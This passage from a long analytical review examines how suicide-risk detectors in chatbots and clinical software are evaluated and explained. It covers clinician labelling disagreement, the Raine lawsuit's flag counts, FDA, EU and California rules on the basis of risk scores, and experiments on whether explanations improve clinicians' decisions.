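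When a sample of n contains no failures, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Here that is 3/600, or 0.5% of all conversations. But only six conversations (1% of the sample) contained any risk, and six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of this size can't detect rare kinds of failure, and that they can't estimate how much risk went unnoticed among users who did not share their data.

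The psychologists judged whether a conversation contained suicidal ideation or self-injury and whether Ash had offered crisis resources. The published results don't break down the 80 missed cases by signal, so we can't tell whether the classifier mostly missed messages like Ruth's or messages like Tom's, and the two problems would need quite different fixes.

Such a breakdown could show whether a classifier missed a risk because of the text it received or because of a flaw in the classifier itself. In one conversation, a user explained a private code in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not react, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources. An auditor could run the classifier again with the explanation included. If it then detected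 the risk, the missing explanation would account for the earlier failure; otherwise, the developer would have to improve the classifier.

### When the clinicians disagree

Five clinical experts independently labelled 200 segments of real chatbot conversations for crisis risk. They disagreed substantially, and the detectors' errors were mostly on the segments where the experts disagreed. An auditor who treated every departure from the majority label as an error would count some of the experts' disagreement as detector error.

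She can measure the disagreement for each signal separately. Suppose two clinicians mark the same 100 messages:

| Signal | Both mark it | Only one marks it | Neither marks it | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 8 | 2 | 90 | 98% | 0.88 |
| Hopelessness | 25 | 30 | 45 | 70% | 0.38 |

If the messages that only one clinician marked divide evenly between the two, each clinician marked hopelessness in 40 messages, including 25 that both marked. Measured against the first clinician, the second would have a sensitivity of only 63%, so a detector with 63% sensitivity for hopelessness would do as well as the second clinician. For preparation, the second clinician would find 8 of the first one's 9 cases, or 89%, so a detector with 63% sensitivity would be clearly worse. A combined kappa for "risk" would hide this difference.

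A detailed comparison can also show what experts disagree about. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight factors after a 90-minute training session. The intraclass correlation measures their agreement by estimating how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, well below the 0.40 researchers usually consider the minimum.

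Agreement was lowest on whether replies made the chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and so rated 92% of the replies 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. An average of their ratings would represent neither view. Replacing the factor with two yes-or-no questions, one about the reminder and one about the referral, would probably help. The psychiatrists could then agree on what a reply contained, though the operator would still have to decide which of the two to require.

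More items don't guarantee more independent judgements, though. Ratings of how severe a harm could be and how likely it was correlated at 0.91, so the psychiatrists hardly distinguished the two. Jafari and colleagues also studied replies, and clinicians may find it easier to agree on whether a user has stated a plan.

Other studies report much better agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians used a structured rubric to rate 90 simulated conversations, and their reliability was 0.77. The three psychiatrists in *Beyond the Flag* (2026) sorted posts into four levels of risk with kappas of 0.94 to 0.96, but those kappas cover only 20 posts. A single psychiatrist labelled the other 496.

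Asking separate questions seems to help, but only to a limited extent. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots in conversations with adolescents, had an automated judge score one criterion at a time, which gave more ratings with a clear majority. Agreement among the three clinicians who rated each conversation was still only moderate (alpha 0.55), partly because they differed on when a criterion applied.

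An auditor should therefore keep every clinician's marks, not just the consensus. She can report errors on unanimous cases separately, since missing a plan that every clinician saw is hard to excuse. She can also repeat the analysis using each clinician's marks as the standard. Lyu and colleagues did this in their study of chatbot rules. When their two raters differed, they used the more experienced rater's labels, but they also kept the other rater's labels and recalculated their results with them.

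### Reconstructing a single case

After a death, investigators want to know what the system detected and when. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a California court. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems counted 213 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages to ChatGPT and flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. According to the complaint, 181 of the flagged messages scored above 50% and 23 above 90%, and the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

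OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The figures in the complaint are one party's allegations.

A genuine log of scores recorded during the conversations can show that a classifier repeatedly detected self-harm content and that the detections became more frequent. Investigators can compare the scores with the thresholds in force at the time and with a record of what the system did. Scores calculated later from saved messages would show only what the classifier could have detected.

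Nobody can tell from the log whether any employee saw the flags, or whether a different response would have prevented the death. A score of 90% normally expresses how strongly the classifier associates a message with the category "self-harm", which could include a question about somebody else. It doesn't mean a 90% chance of an attempt. Counts of mentions and matches from a phrase list can both include denials.

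A record of signals would let investigators look for the day intent or preparation first appeared, read the exact words, and check whether the system's response changed. For that, the operator has to store the signals and evidence spans with the score, the threshold, the model and rule versions, and the action taken, even if the law requires it to keep less.

Even then, someone who knows how a case ended will easily find warning signs. To judge whether the system should have alerted a person earlier, investigators also need the records of other users with the same signals, so they can count how many the same rule would have flagged.

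## Which laws and regulators ask for the basis of a risk decision?

Several of the laws described here require more than a risk score alone, depending on the country, who uses the output and what happens to the person afterwards. None of them requires a classifier to name signals such as hopelessness or preparation.

| Rule | Is a bare score enough? |
|---|---|
| US device law, for software that claims the decision-support exemption | No |
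| US device law, for software regulated as a device | Left open |
| US rule on certified health-record systems, until 28 December 2026 | Yes, if the developer also describes the tool |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Left open |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | No |
| EU data protection law, for automated decisions with serious effects | No |
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | Yes |

### The American exemption for decision support

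The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Software can count as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises professionals. To qualify, the software must meet all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or measuring system.
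2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The "signals" in the first criterion are measurements such as a heart tracing, not clinical signals in a text. A classifier that reads notes can meet this criterion, but one that analyses a patient's voice, as Anian does, might not, because the FDA treats software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough as a device.

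The fourth criterion is only a condition for the exemption. A company whose product fails it can still sell the product as a device, subject to the FDA's requirements for that type of device. The exemption does not require regulated devices to give reasons for their output.

### Risk scores in 2022 and 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that produced a risk score failed the third criterion. Adding reasons to the score would not have helped, because the software had to meet all four criteria. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA deleted the sentence about risk scores when it revised the guidance on 6 January 2026, without asking for public comment first. The FDA issued a corrected version on 29 January and still listed the January guidance as final in September.

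Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that gives one specific output still fails the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) points out that the 6 January version of the guidance left unclear when only one option would count as clinically appropriate.

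The FDA gives examples of risk prediction software for which it does not enforce its requirements. One predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Another estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The FDA will continue to regulate the cardiovascular software if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

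The Mass General Brigham model, which forecasts suicide attempts within 90 days, looks fairly similar to these examples, but an alarm that tells a nurse to call Tom now does not. The FDA classes software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional. It reasons that someone making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. An urgent alarm would therefore not be exempt even if it came with a clear list of signals.

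A forecast for the coming week, like the one from Harvard, is harder to classify. None of the FDA's examples concerns suicide, and the time window alone doesn't consistently determine which of them count as devices. Software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure remains a device because it supports time-critical decisions, although the example gives no time window.

### What counts as the basis of a recommendation

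The FDA recommends that a developer meet the fourth criterion by stating the software's intended use, identifying its inputs, and explaining in plain language how the developer built and tested it. This information could be the same for every patient, but the FDA also recommends showing the professional relevant information about the particular patient, including any missing or unexpected data. It adds that the professional will understand a recommendation better if she can see how the software applied its logic to that patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline.

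One of the FDA's examples suggests that a bare score would fail. The software in it recommends follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA gives three reasons why it doesn't meet the fourth criterion:

- The professional can't tell which information from the record the software considers.
- She gets too little detail about the development and validation data to judge whether the results apply to her patients.
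- She has no information about the key variables that influenced the recommendations.

The third reason is the closest the FDA comes in the guidance to asking for a feature-level explanation. But the FDA considers the three reasons together, so it is unclear whether the third would be enough alone. The FDA also doesn't say that the key variables must be clinical signals, or that the software must show their weights or evidence spans. The guidance is not binding, and developers may find another way to make the basis reviewable.

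Clinical signals would still make this criterion easier to meet. The FDA expects recommendations to rest on information whose meaning the professional can understand, and "preparation: letters to the kids" is much easier to understand than 768 activations. *FDA loosens the reins*, by the law firm McDermott, notes that risk-score software falls outside the exemption if it uses inputs with no established relevance to the recommendation. A classifier whose score depended on mentions of the night might not qualify for this reason. The guidance doesn't specify whether a text classifier's "inputs" are the messages or the features it extracts from them.

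The exemption also covers only software for professionals, whom the FDA defines as people licensed, registered or certified to provide health care. Crisis line volunteers often have none of these credentials, and neither do most chatbot users who see a banner, so an operator couldn't rely on the exemption for software aimed at them. The operator could still argue that the software has no medical purpose and is therefore not a device.

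### A label for the tool

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers the health-record software used by hospitals and clinics. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes it as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health-record systems. The rule, finalised in late 2023, required developers to disclose 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools.

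The HTI-1 rule's definition of a predictive tool included classification, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so the rule could cover a suicide risk classifier built into a certified system. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the attributes that users had to be able to read in plain language, on the screen or through a link: the tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data.

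The California Attorney General (2026) compared this information to a nutrition label. A clinician could use it to find out what kind of data a model was trained on, but not why the model gave Tom a score of 0.40. A developer could comply with the rule without giving reasons for a score, as long as it described the tool properly.

Even this duty is ending. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, published a rule called HTI-5 on 28 October 2026. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule removes all source-attribute requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools from 28 December 2026.

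ONC argues that many certification requirements no longer improve the products and take developers' resources away from innovation. It removed 14 of 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but it kept this cut. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers of predictive tools to check what customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination laws still require of them. A hospital that wants the same information, or reasons for individual scores, may have to negotiate for it.

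### The EU's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and a suicide risk classifier can be high-risk in two ways. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually a medical device that an outside body has to assess, and AI in such a device is high-risk. Annex III of the Act also lists systems that classify emergency calls or triage emergency patients, which would probably include a hospital's triage tool. It is less clear whether a chat with a crisis line counts as an emergency call, and a chatbot company's self-harm detector may fall outside both groups.

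In 2026 the EU postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. "Where applicable" seems to allow for systems without that ability. The text doesn't settle whether a risk score alone is enough. A provider could argue that a well-calibrated score is interpretable on its own, and a regulator could reply that nobody can use 0.40 appropriately without knowing whether it came from Ruth or Tom.

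Article 14 concerns human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. The article mentions interpretation tools as something they can take into account, but doesn't require the provider to supply any. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation can overrule a bare score, so Article 14 doesn't clearly exclude one. (Whether reviewers do overrule wrong scores is a question for experiments.)

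Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

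"You scored 0.8" would not be the kind of explanation Article 86 requires. But the organisation has to explain only its decision, not give a full account of the model. A hospital might comply by explaining that a score prompted a review, and that a psychiatrist then kept the patient in because he had described a plan. Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A patient triaged in an emergency department could therefore have a right to an explanation that a patient on a psychiatric ward lacks.

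### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only in certain cases, such as with explicit consent, and sets stricter conditions for health data. Article 15 gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

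In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for an organisation to avoid these rules by saying that the software only supplies a score and somebody else decides. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked for details, SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

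The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender would have made the decision but only the agency would have the information needed to explain it.

A company that sells suicide risk scores to clinics could be in a similar position if staff nearly always act on the score, though this is an inference because the ruling concerned credit and contracts. The effect on the person must also be serious enough. Showing them a banner with a helpline number probably isn't, but calling the police or refusing them a hospital bed could be.

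In February 2025, the Court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on a case where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but it may be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the answer would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

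For Tom, such an explanation might be "Without the sentence about the letters and the dog, your score would have been 0.12, and nobody would have contacted you." The invented additive detector provides this directly when preparation is set to 0. The developer of an opaque classifier could also get it by editing the message and scoring it again, so the ruling doesn't require named signals. But the words "actually applied" seem to require that the explanation be faithful. If a language model wrote a list of sensible reasons afterwards, and those reasons had no effect on the score, the list would not describe the procedure the company used.

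### California's chatbot law

California's *SB243* regulates companion chatbots. An analysis for the California Legislature names Replika and Character.ai as platforms explicitly marketed for companionship, unlike general-use models such as ChatGPT. The main safety duty, as the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) summarises it, requires operators to have a protocol that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and to publish the details on their websites. An operator could meet this duty with a single score and a threshold.

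From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe the protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation. It can't include personal information about users. The statute requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, but doesn't define them. A detector built on the Columbia scale would arguably meet that standard, but so might a well-tested score. Neither the detection duty nor the reporting duty requires signals.

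According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have required operators to report how often suicidal ideation occurred, and whether the user had expressed it or the chatbot had prompted it. The draft would also have required regular third-party audits, with a published summary of the findings.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of ideation because it depends heavily on false alarms. The assumed detector raised about 5,110 alarms among 100,000 users, of which 120 were correct. A competitor with the same users and sensitivity, but a specificity of 99%, would raise about 1,120 alarms, also with 120 correct. If each alarm produced one referral, the first company would report more than four times as many referrals as the competitor, and a reader of the state's figures couldn't tell whether its users were in greater distress or its detector was worse.

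## Do signal-level explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Human oversight of a classifier works only if the clinician notices its mistakes. Developers hope explanations will help, but studies differ in whether they measure stated trust (how far clinicians say they trust the system), appropriate reliance (whether they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong) or accuracy (how many of their final decisions are correct).

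Suppose a nurse has to decide for each of 100 messages whether the writer needs a call today. A detector has already given the right answer for 80 of them and the wrong answer for 20. In this invented example, explanations make her trust the detector more:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong answers overruled | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
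| Correct decisions | 70% | 78% |
| Correct decisions if the detector is right only half the time | 62.5% | 52.5% |

A clinician's trust in a detector and her overall accuracy can both rise even as she almost stops catching the detector's errors. Her employer might not notice until the detector performs worse, perhaps after an update or with a different group of patients. A study therefore has to include cases where the detector is wrong to find out whether explanations help clinicians catch errors.

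### What raises stated trust

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on whether explanations lead clinicians to trust a system enough to use it, but not so much that they defer to it when it is wrong. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) describes the review's findings as mixed. Clear, short and clinically relevant explanations can raise trust, while confusing or poorly matched ones can have no effect or lower it.

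Medical imaging has more studies, and their results look more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counted 33 assessments of trust, of which 24 found an increase and seven found mixed effects.

But clinicians may trust a system for poor reasons. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI's diagnoses by about 17.5% compared with the AI alone. Trust varied more with whether clinicians agreed with the AI, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.80 when they didn't. When the system showed low confidence in a prediction, trust averaged 6.96, compared with 6.95 for confident predictions, although a doctor should presumably trust an uncertain diagnosis less.

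Surveys and interviews mostly record what clinicians want. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of acute-care staff said understanding how an AI produces its output increases their trust, and only 47% considered AI reliable and accurate. HIV clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* wanted to know why a patient was flagged as high-risk before deciding whether and how to act. The clinicians in Eindhoven asked for much the same. These findings are good reasons to offer explanations, but they don't show whether explanations improve decisions.

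### Heat maps and biased advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this by giving clinicians some deliberately biased AI advice. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. The explanations were heat maps, which coloured the areas of a chest X-ray that had most influenced the model.

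*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) found that an accurate AI raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them, compared with no AI. Most of the gain therefore came from the predictions. A biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. That difference could be due to chance, so the heat maps didn't reliably help clinicians recognise bad advice.

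The harm from biased advice probably carries over to text, since it occurred with or without an explanation. The failure of the heat maps may not carry over, because a reviewer can read a highlighted sentence and judge what it means, whereas with a coloured patch on an X-ray she has to work out what the model detected. Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that researchers still have a lot to do to develop explanations that clinicians can understand.

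The imaging review reports better results for decisions overall. Of the 34 studies that measured the effect on decisions, 23 found improved diagnostic performance and four found no significant change. But some of those improvements include the effect of the AI itself. In one study, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when doctors received AI assistance with explanations, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the explanations.

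### Named features and the choice of an antidepressant

The prescribing experiment in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations that were closer to clinical signals, because they named facts about the patient. It recruited 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each chose a drug for 17 short written cases. Five cases came without advice, eight with a good recommendation and four with a poor one. The researchers had prepared the recommendations themselves but presented them as the output of machine learning models.

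Each recommendation had one of four kinds of explanation:

- no explanation;
- a "placebo", which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes;
- four features of the patient's medical history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation;
- prescribing rules of thumb, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

For each case, five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. A clinician's score was the rating of the drug she chose. Without advice, the average score was 0.357.

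| Explanation | Average score with good advice | Average score with poor advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Named features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The clinicians' average score across all cases with advice was 0.356, almost exactly the same as without it. They would have scored 0.667 by always following the top recommendation. They ignored much of the good advice, and the poor advice lowered their score about as much as the good advice raised it.

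Poor advice with named features was the only combination that led to significantly worse choices than no advice. The difference between 0.262 for this combination and 0.298 for poor advice with no explanation was not significant, so the result doesn't prove that naming the features made poor advice more harmful. But naming them didn't protect clinicians from a bad recommendation.

The clinicians also did not seem to notice that poor advice had made their decisions worse. Their average confidence after poor advice with named features was 3.67 out of 5, the same as without any advice. Asking them what they thought of the advice would also have been a poor way to predict whether they used it. Clinicians who knew more about machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful, yet those who were extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared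 with 34% for those with no such knowledge.

The experiment differs from daily work in several ways. Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so participants couldn't learn when to rely on one. The cases were short, participants couldn't question a patient, and a third of the advice was poor. Choosing among 24 drugs is also harder than deciding whether Tom's message mentions preparations for suicide, so a reviewer might do better with a list of signals.

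In a newer comparison in thoracic surgery (Hur and colleagues, 2025), doctors moved further towards an AI's advice when SHAP values came with a written clinical explanation than when they saw the values alone. A clearer explanation can therefore change decisions as well as opinions. That is welcome if the advice is good, but greater acceptance doesn't show that doctors are relying on the AI appropriately.

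### Ratings, interviews and workshops in mental health

Fong and colleagues asked 28 psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants to rate seven ways of explaining their psychosis classifier, CHiRPE, on a scale from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable).

| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bars for single words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with coloured words | 2.50 |
| Bars for symptom domains | 3.71 |
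| One summary of the evidence | 4.08 |
| Summaries for several symptoms | 4.21 |
| Influential sentences, grouped by symptom | 4.25 |
| Symptom bars with one summary | 4.32 |

The top four formats did not differ significantly from one another, but the two standard SHAP formats came last by a wide margin. This is decent evidence that these clinicians found symptoms and sentences easier to understand than word weights. The clinicians did not assess patients in the ten-minute questionnaire, so it provides no evidence about decisions. It also introduced CHiRPE as more than 90% accurate and "very exciting", which may have encouraged generous ratings.

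A readable explanation can also be wrong. Another language model wrote the summaries, each with a short quotation from the interviewee. In an automatic check, about 7% of the statements contradicted the source. The participants rated how understandable the summaries were, but nobody tested whether they would spot these errors.

Kelly and colleagues interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients at a Danish online clinic, and watched each of them try out a model that uses questionnaires to recommend treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. Watching clinicians use a system is more informative than asking them to rate it. The screen showed how certain the model was, and which answers and scores counted for and against its recommendation.

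One of the four invented patients had a fear of heights but low scores on the main questionnaires. Several psychologists overlooked his answer that he had a phobia until they saw it listed in the explanation. Here the explanation helped as a signal should, by directing them to a relevant fact that they could verify in the record.

One psychologist trusted the model more because it agreed with their own judgment, but added that both might be wrong. All five missed reading what applicants wrote about themselves, which they normally do and which the model did not use. They worried that questionnaire answers alone could hide suicide risk or a more complicated problem. They would let the model send clear cases to an interview, but would not let it turn anyone away.

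Interviews with five psychologists can show how people misread a screen and what information they need, but not how often explanations prevent errors. The study didn't compare the psychologists' decisions with and without explanations. All five worked at the same clinic and were fairly positive about AI from the start.

DepressionSymp is the tool closest to a detector of clinical signals. It lists symptoms and risks from a person's post, largely in the person's own words. *A Large Language Model–Based System for Depression Symptom Identification* (Alotaibi, Sas and Rahmani, 2026) describes two versions developed with mental health practitioners. Six practitioners reviewed the first and another eight reviewed the second. Each marked the symptoms in five posts, then compared their marks with the system's list.

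The practitioners liked the lists because they were quick to scan and useful for planning treatment. Several found symptoms on them that they had missed and, on reflection, considered valid. These may have been real oversights, or the practitioners may have been swayed by seeing the symptoms listed. The study had no independent standard for telling which, and the practitioners themselves raised the risk of relying too much on the system.

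Practitioners had the most doubts about the category called "risk". The second version sometimes classified a statement as risk when a practitioner interpreted it differently, for instance as a reference to medication rather than self-harm. One practitioner would have trusted the system if it had left risk out. This is a problem for a suicide risk classifier, because users might readily accept a signal such as "poor sleep" but still distrust its assessment of danger.

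The workshops also showed that a condensed list can leave out useful information. One practitioner pays attention to how often clients express hopelessness, because repetition can indicate severity, but DepressionSymp sometimes merged repeated statements into one entry. If Ruth had written in five different ways that nothing would change, her record might show hopelessness only once.

### The doctor who never changed a judgement

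REVEAL predicts type 2 diabetes from clinical notes. It is outside mental health, but its explanations are written reasons. One language model produces several predictions with explanations, and a smaller one estimates which are credible. One senior endocrinologist assessed patients from their last two notes, then reassessed them after reading REVEAL's explanations (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*).

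The doctor kept every original judgement. Chaturvedi and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations are not unduly persuasive. In two of the four cases they describe, REVEAL's prediction contradicted the doctor's judgement and was wrong, so the doctor was right to ignore it. In a third, both were right. In the fourth, both predicted a high risk for a patient with no recorded diabetes diagnosis, although the patient may have been diagnosed after the records ended.

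The explanations changed none of the doctor's four judgements, so they improved none, but one doctor and four cases can't support much of a conclusion. Even if the cases were independent, zero changes out of four would be compatible with a true rate of change as high as 60%. The doctor had also committed to an answer before seeing the explanation, which may make people less willing to change their minds. A busy reviewer who sees the score and the reasons first might behave very differently.

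### Can quoted words answer the "false reassurance" objection?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made the best-known case against relying on explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They accept that explanations can help developers understand how a model behaves in general. But they argue that a clinician can't use an explanation to confirm that a particular decision is right, and that it may give her false confidence in that decision.

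A heat map that highlights part of a lung shows which area influenced the model, but not what in that area did so. A doctor who sees a suspicious shadow there will tend to assume that the model detected it too, when it may have responded to something else. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather have developers test the whole model thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes some authors who argue similarly that clinicians don't need a detailed explanation of every recommendation if they have good reason to think the system is accurate and reliable.

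A defender of clinical signals can reply that "Preparation: 'I've written letters to the kids'" is much more specific than a heat map. It names the signal and quotes the words the detector based it on. If the message is about letters a friend wrote, the reviewer can see that the detector is wrong. Reviewers can't check highlighted words this way when no signal is named, as Thomas's example of the girl who denied having a plan showed.

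REVEAL offers a small example that supports this reply. One of its explanations listed "hypertriglyceridemia" (high levels of certain fats in the blood) but cited a glucose reading as evidence. The endocrinologist spotted the mismatch and called the statement inaccurate, a check that a risk score alone would not have allowed.

But the reply answers only part of the objection. Even a genuine quotation may not be the reason for the score, and it might draw attention away from a signal the detector missed. Suppose the detector marks active ideation in Tom's message and quotes him correctly, but overlooks the letters. A reviewer who confirms the quotation may stop reading because she feels she has checked the record.

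In the antidepressant experiment, the named features came from the patient's history, so clinicians could check them against the case description. That check would not have exposed a poor recommendation, because the mistake was in choosing the drug based on that history. Quotations should therefore help a reviewer more in checking whether a signal is present than in deciding whether a score of 0.40 is right or what to do about it.

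None of the studies described here tested whether signal-level explanations improve clinicians' decisions. Fong and colleagues included quotations in some formats but collected only ratings, and Alotaibi and colleagues had no comparison group. Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025) complain in *From Explainability to Action*, a position paper on mental health screening, that researchers rarely assess an explanation's faithfulness, clinical usefulness and effect on trust together.

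A direct test would show clinicians the same messages but randomly assign them to see the text alone, the text with a score, the text with a score and named signals, or the text with a score, named signals and quotations. Some records would contain planted errors. One might attribute a friend's letters to the writer, to test whether quotations help clinicians reject a false signal. Another might quote Tom's suicidal thoughts correctly but leave out his preparations, to test whether quotations make clinicians less likely to notice a missing signal.

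The researchers could then count how often clinicians chose the right response, how long they took, and how often they repeated the detector's mistake. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured over-reliance in a similar way, by recording when doctors submitted a diagnosis that matched an incorrect AI suggestion. The trial would have to be far larger than the mental health studies above. It would need about 390 judgements of planted errors in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors caught. It would need more judgements if each clinician made several.

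## What do auditable signals cost, and when is a single score enough?

Naming signals can make a detector less accurate, add false alarms, take up clinicians' time and expose users' private words. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a black box. Her experience came partly from predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the performance of the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1%. Because the team could read the models, it found faults in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Fixing these improved the predictions significantly.

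A crisis line could benefit in the same way, but comparisons on text give less consistent support to Rudin's claim.

### Accuracy on crisis chats and Reddit posts

In *Text Psychometrics*, Low and colleagues compared several kinds of detector on 13 problems that counsellors at Crisis Text Line had recorded, from suicide to bullying. For each problem, a detector had to separate conversations about it from conversations about the others. In a second test, the detector had to recognise which forum a Reddit post came from. The table gives average AUCs.

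| Detector | Labelled training examples | Crisis Text Line | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC (general lexicon) | 4,000 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 300 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 4,000 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Similarity to the lexicon's phrases | None | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2B (small open language model) | None | 0.61 | Not tested |
| Gemma 7B (larger open language model) | None | 0.82 | Not tested |
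| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | Not tested | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | None | Not tested | 0.91 |

The similarity method finds the part of a text closest in meaning to a listed phrase, so "attempted suicide" can match "suicide attempt".

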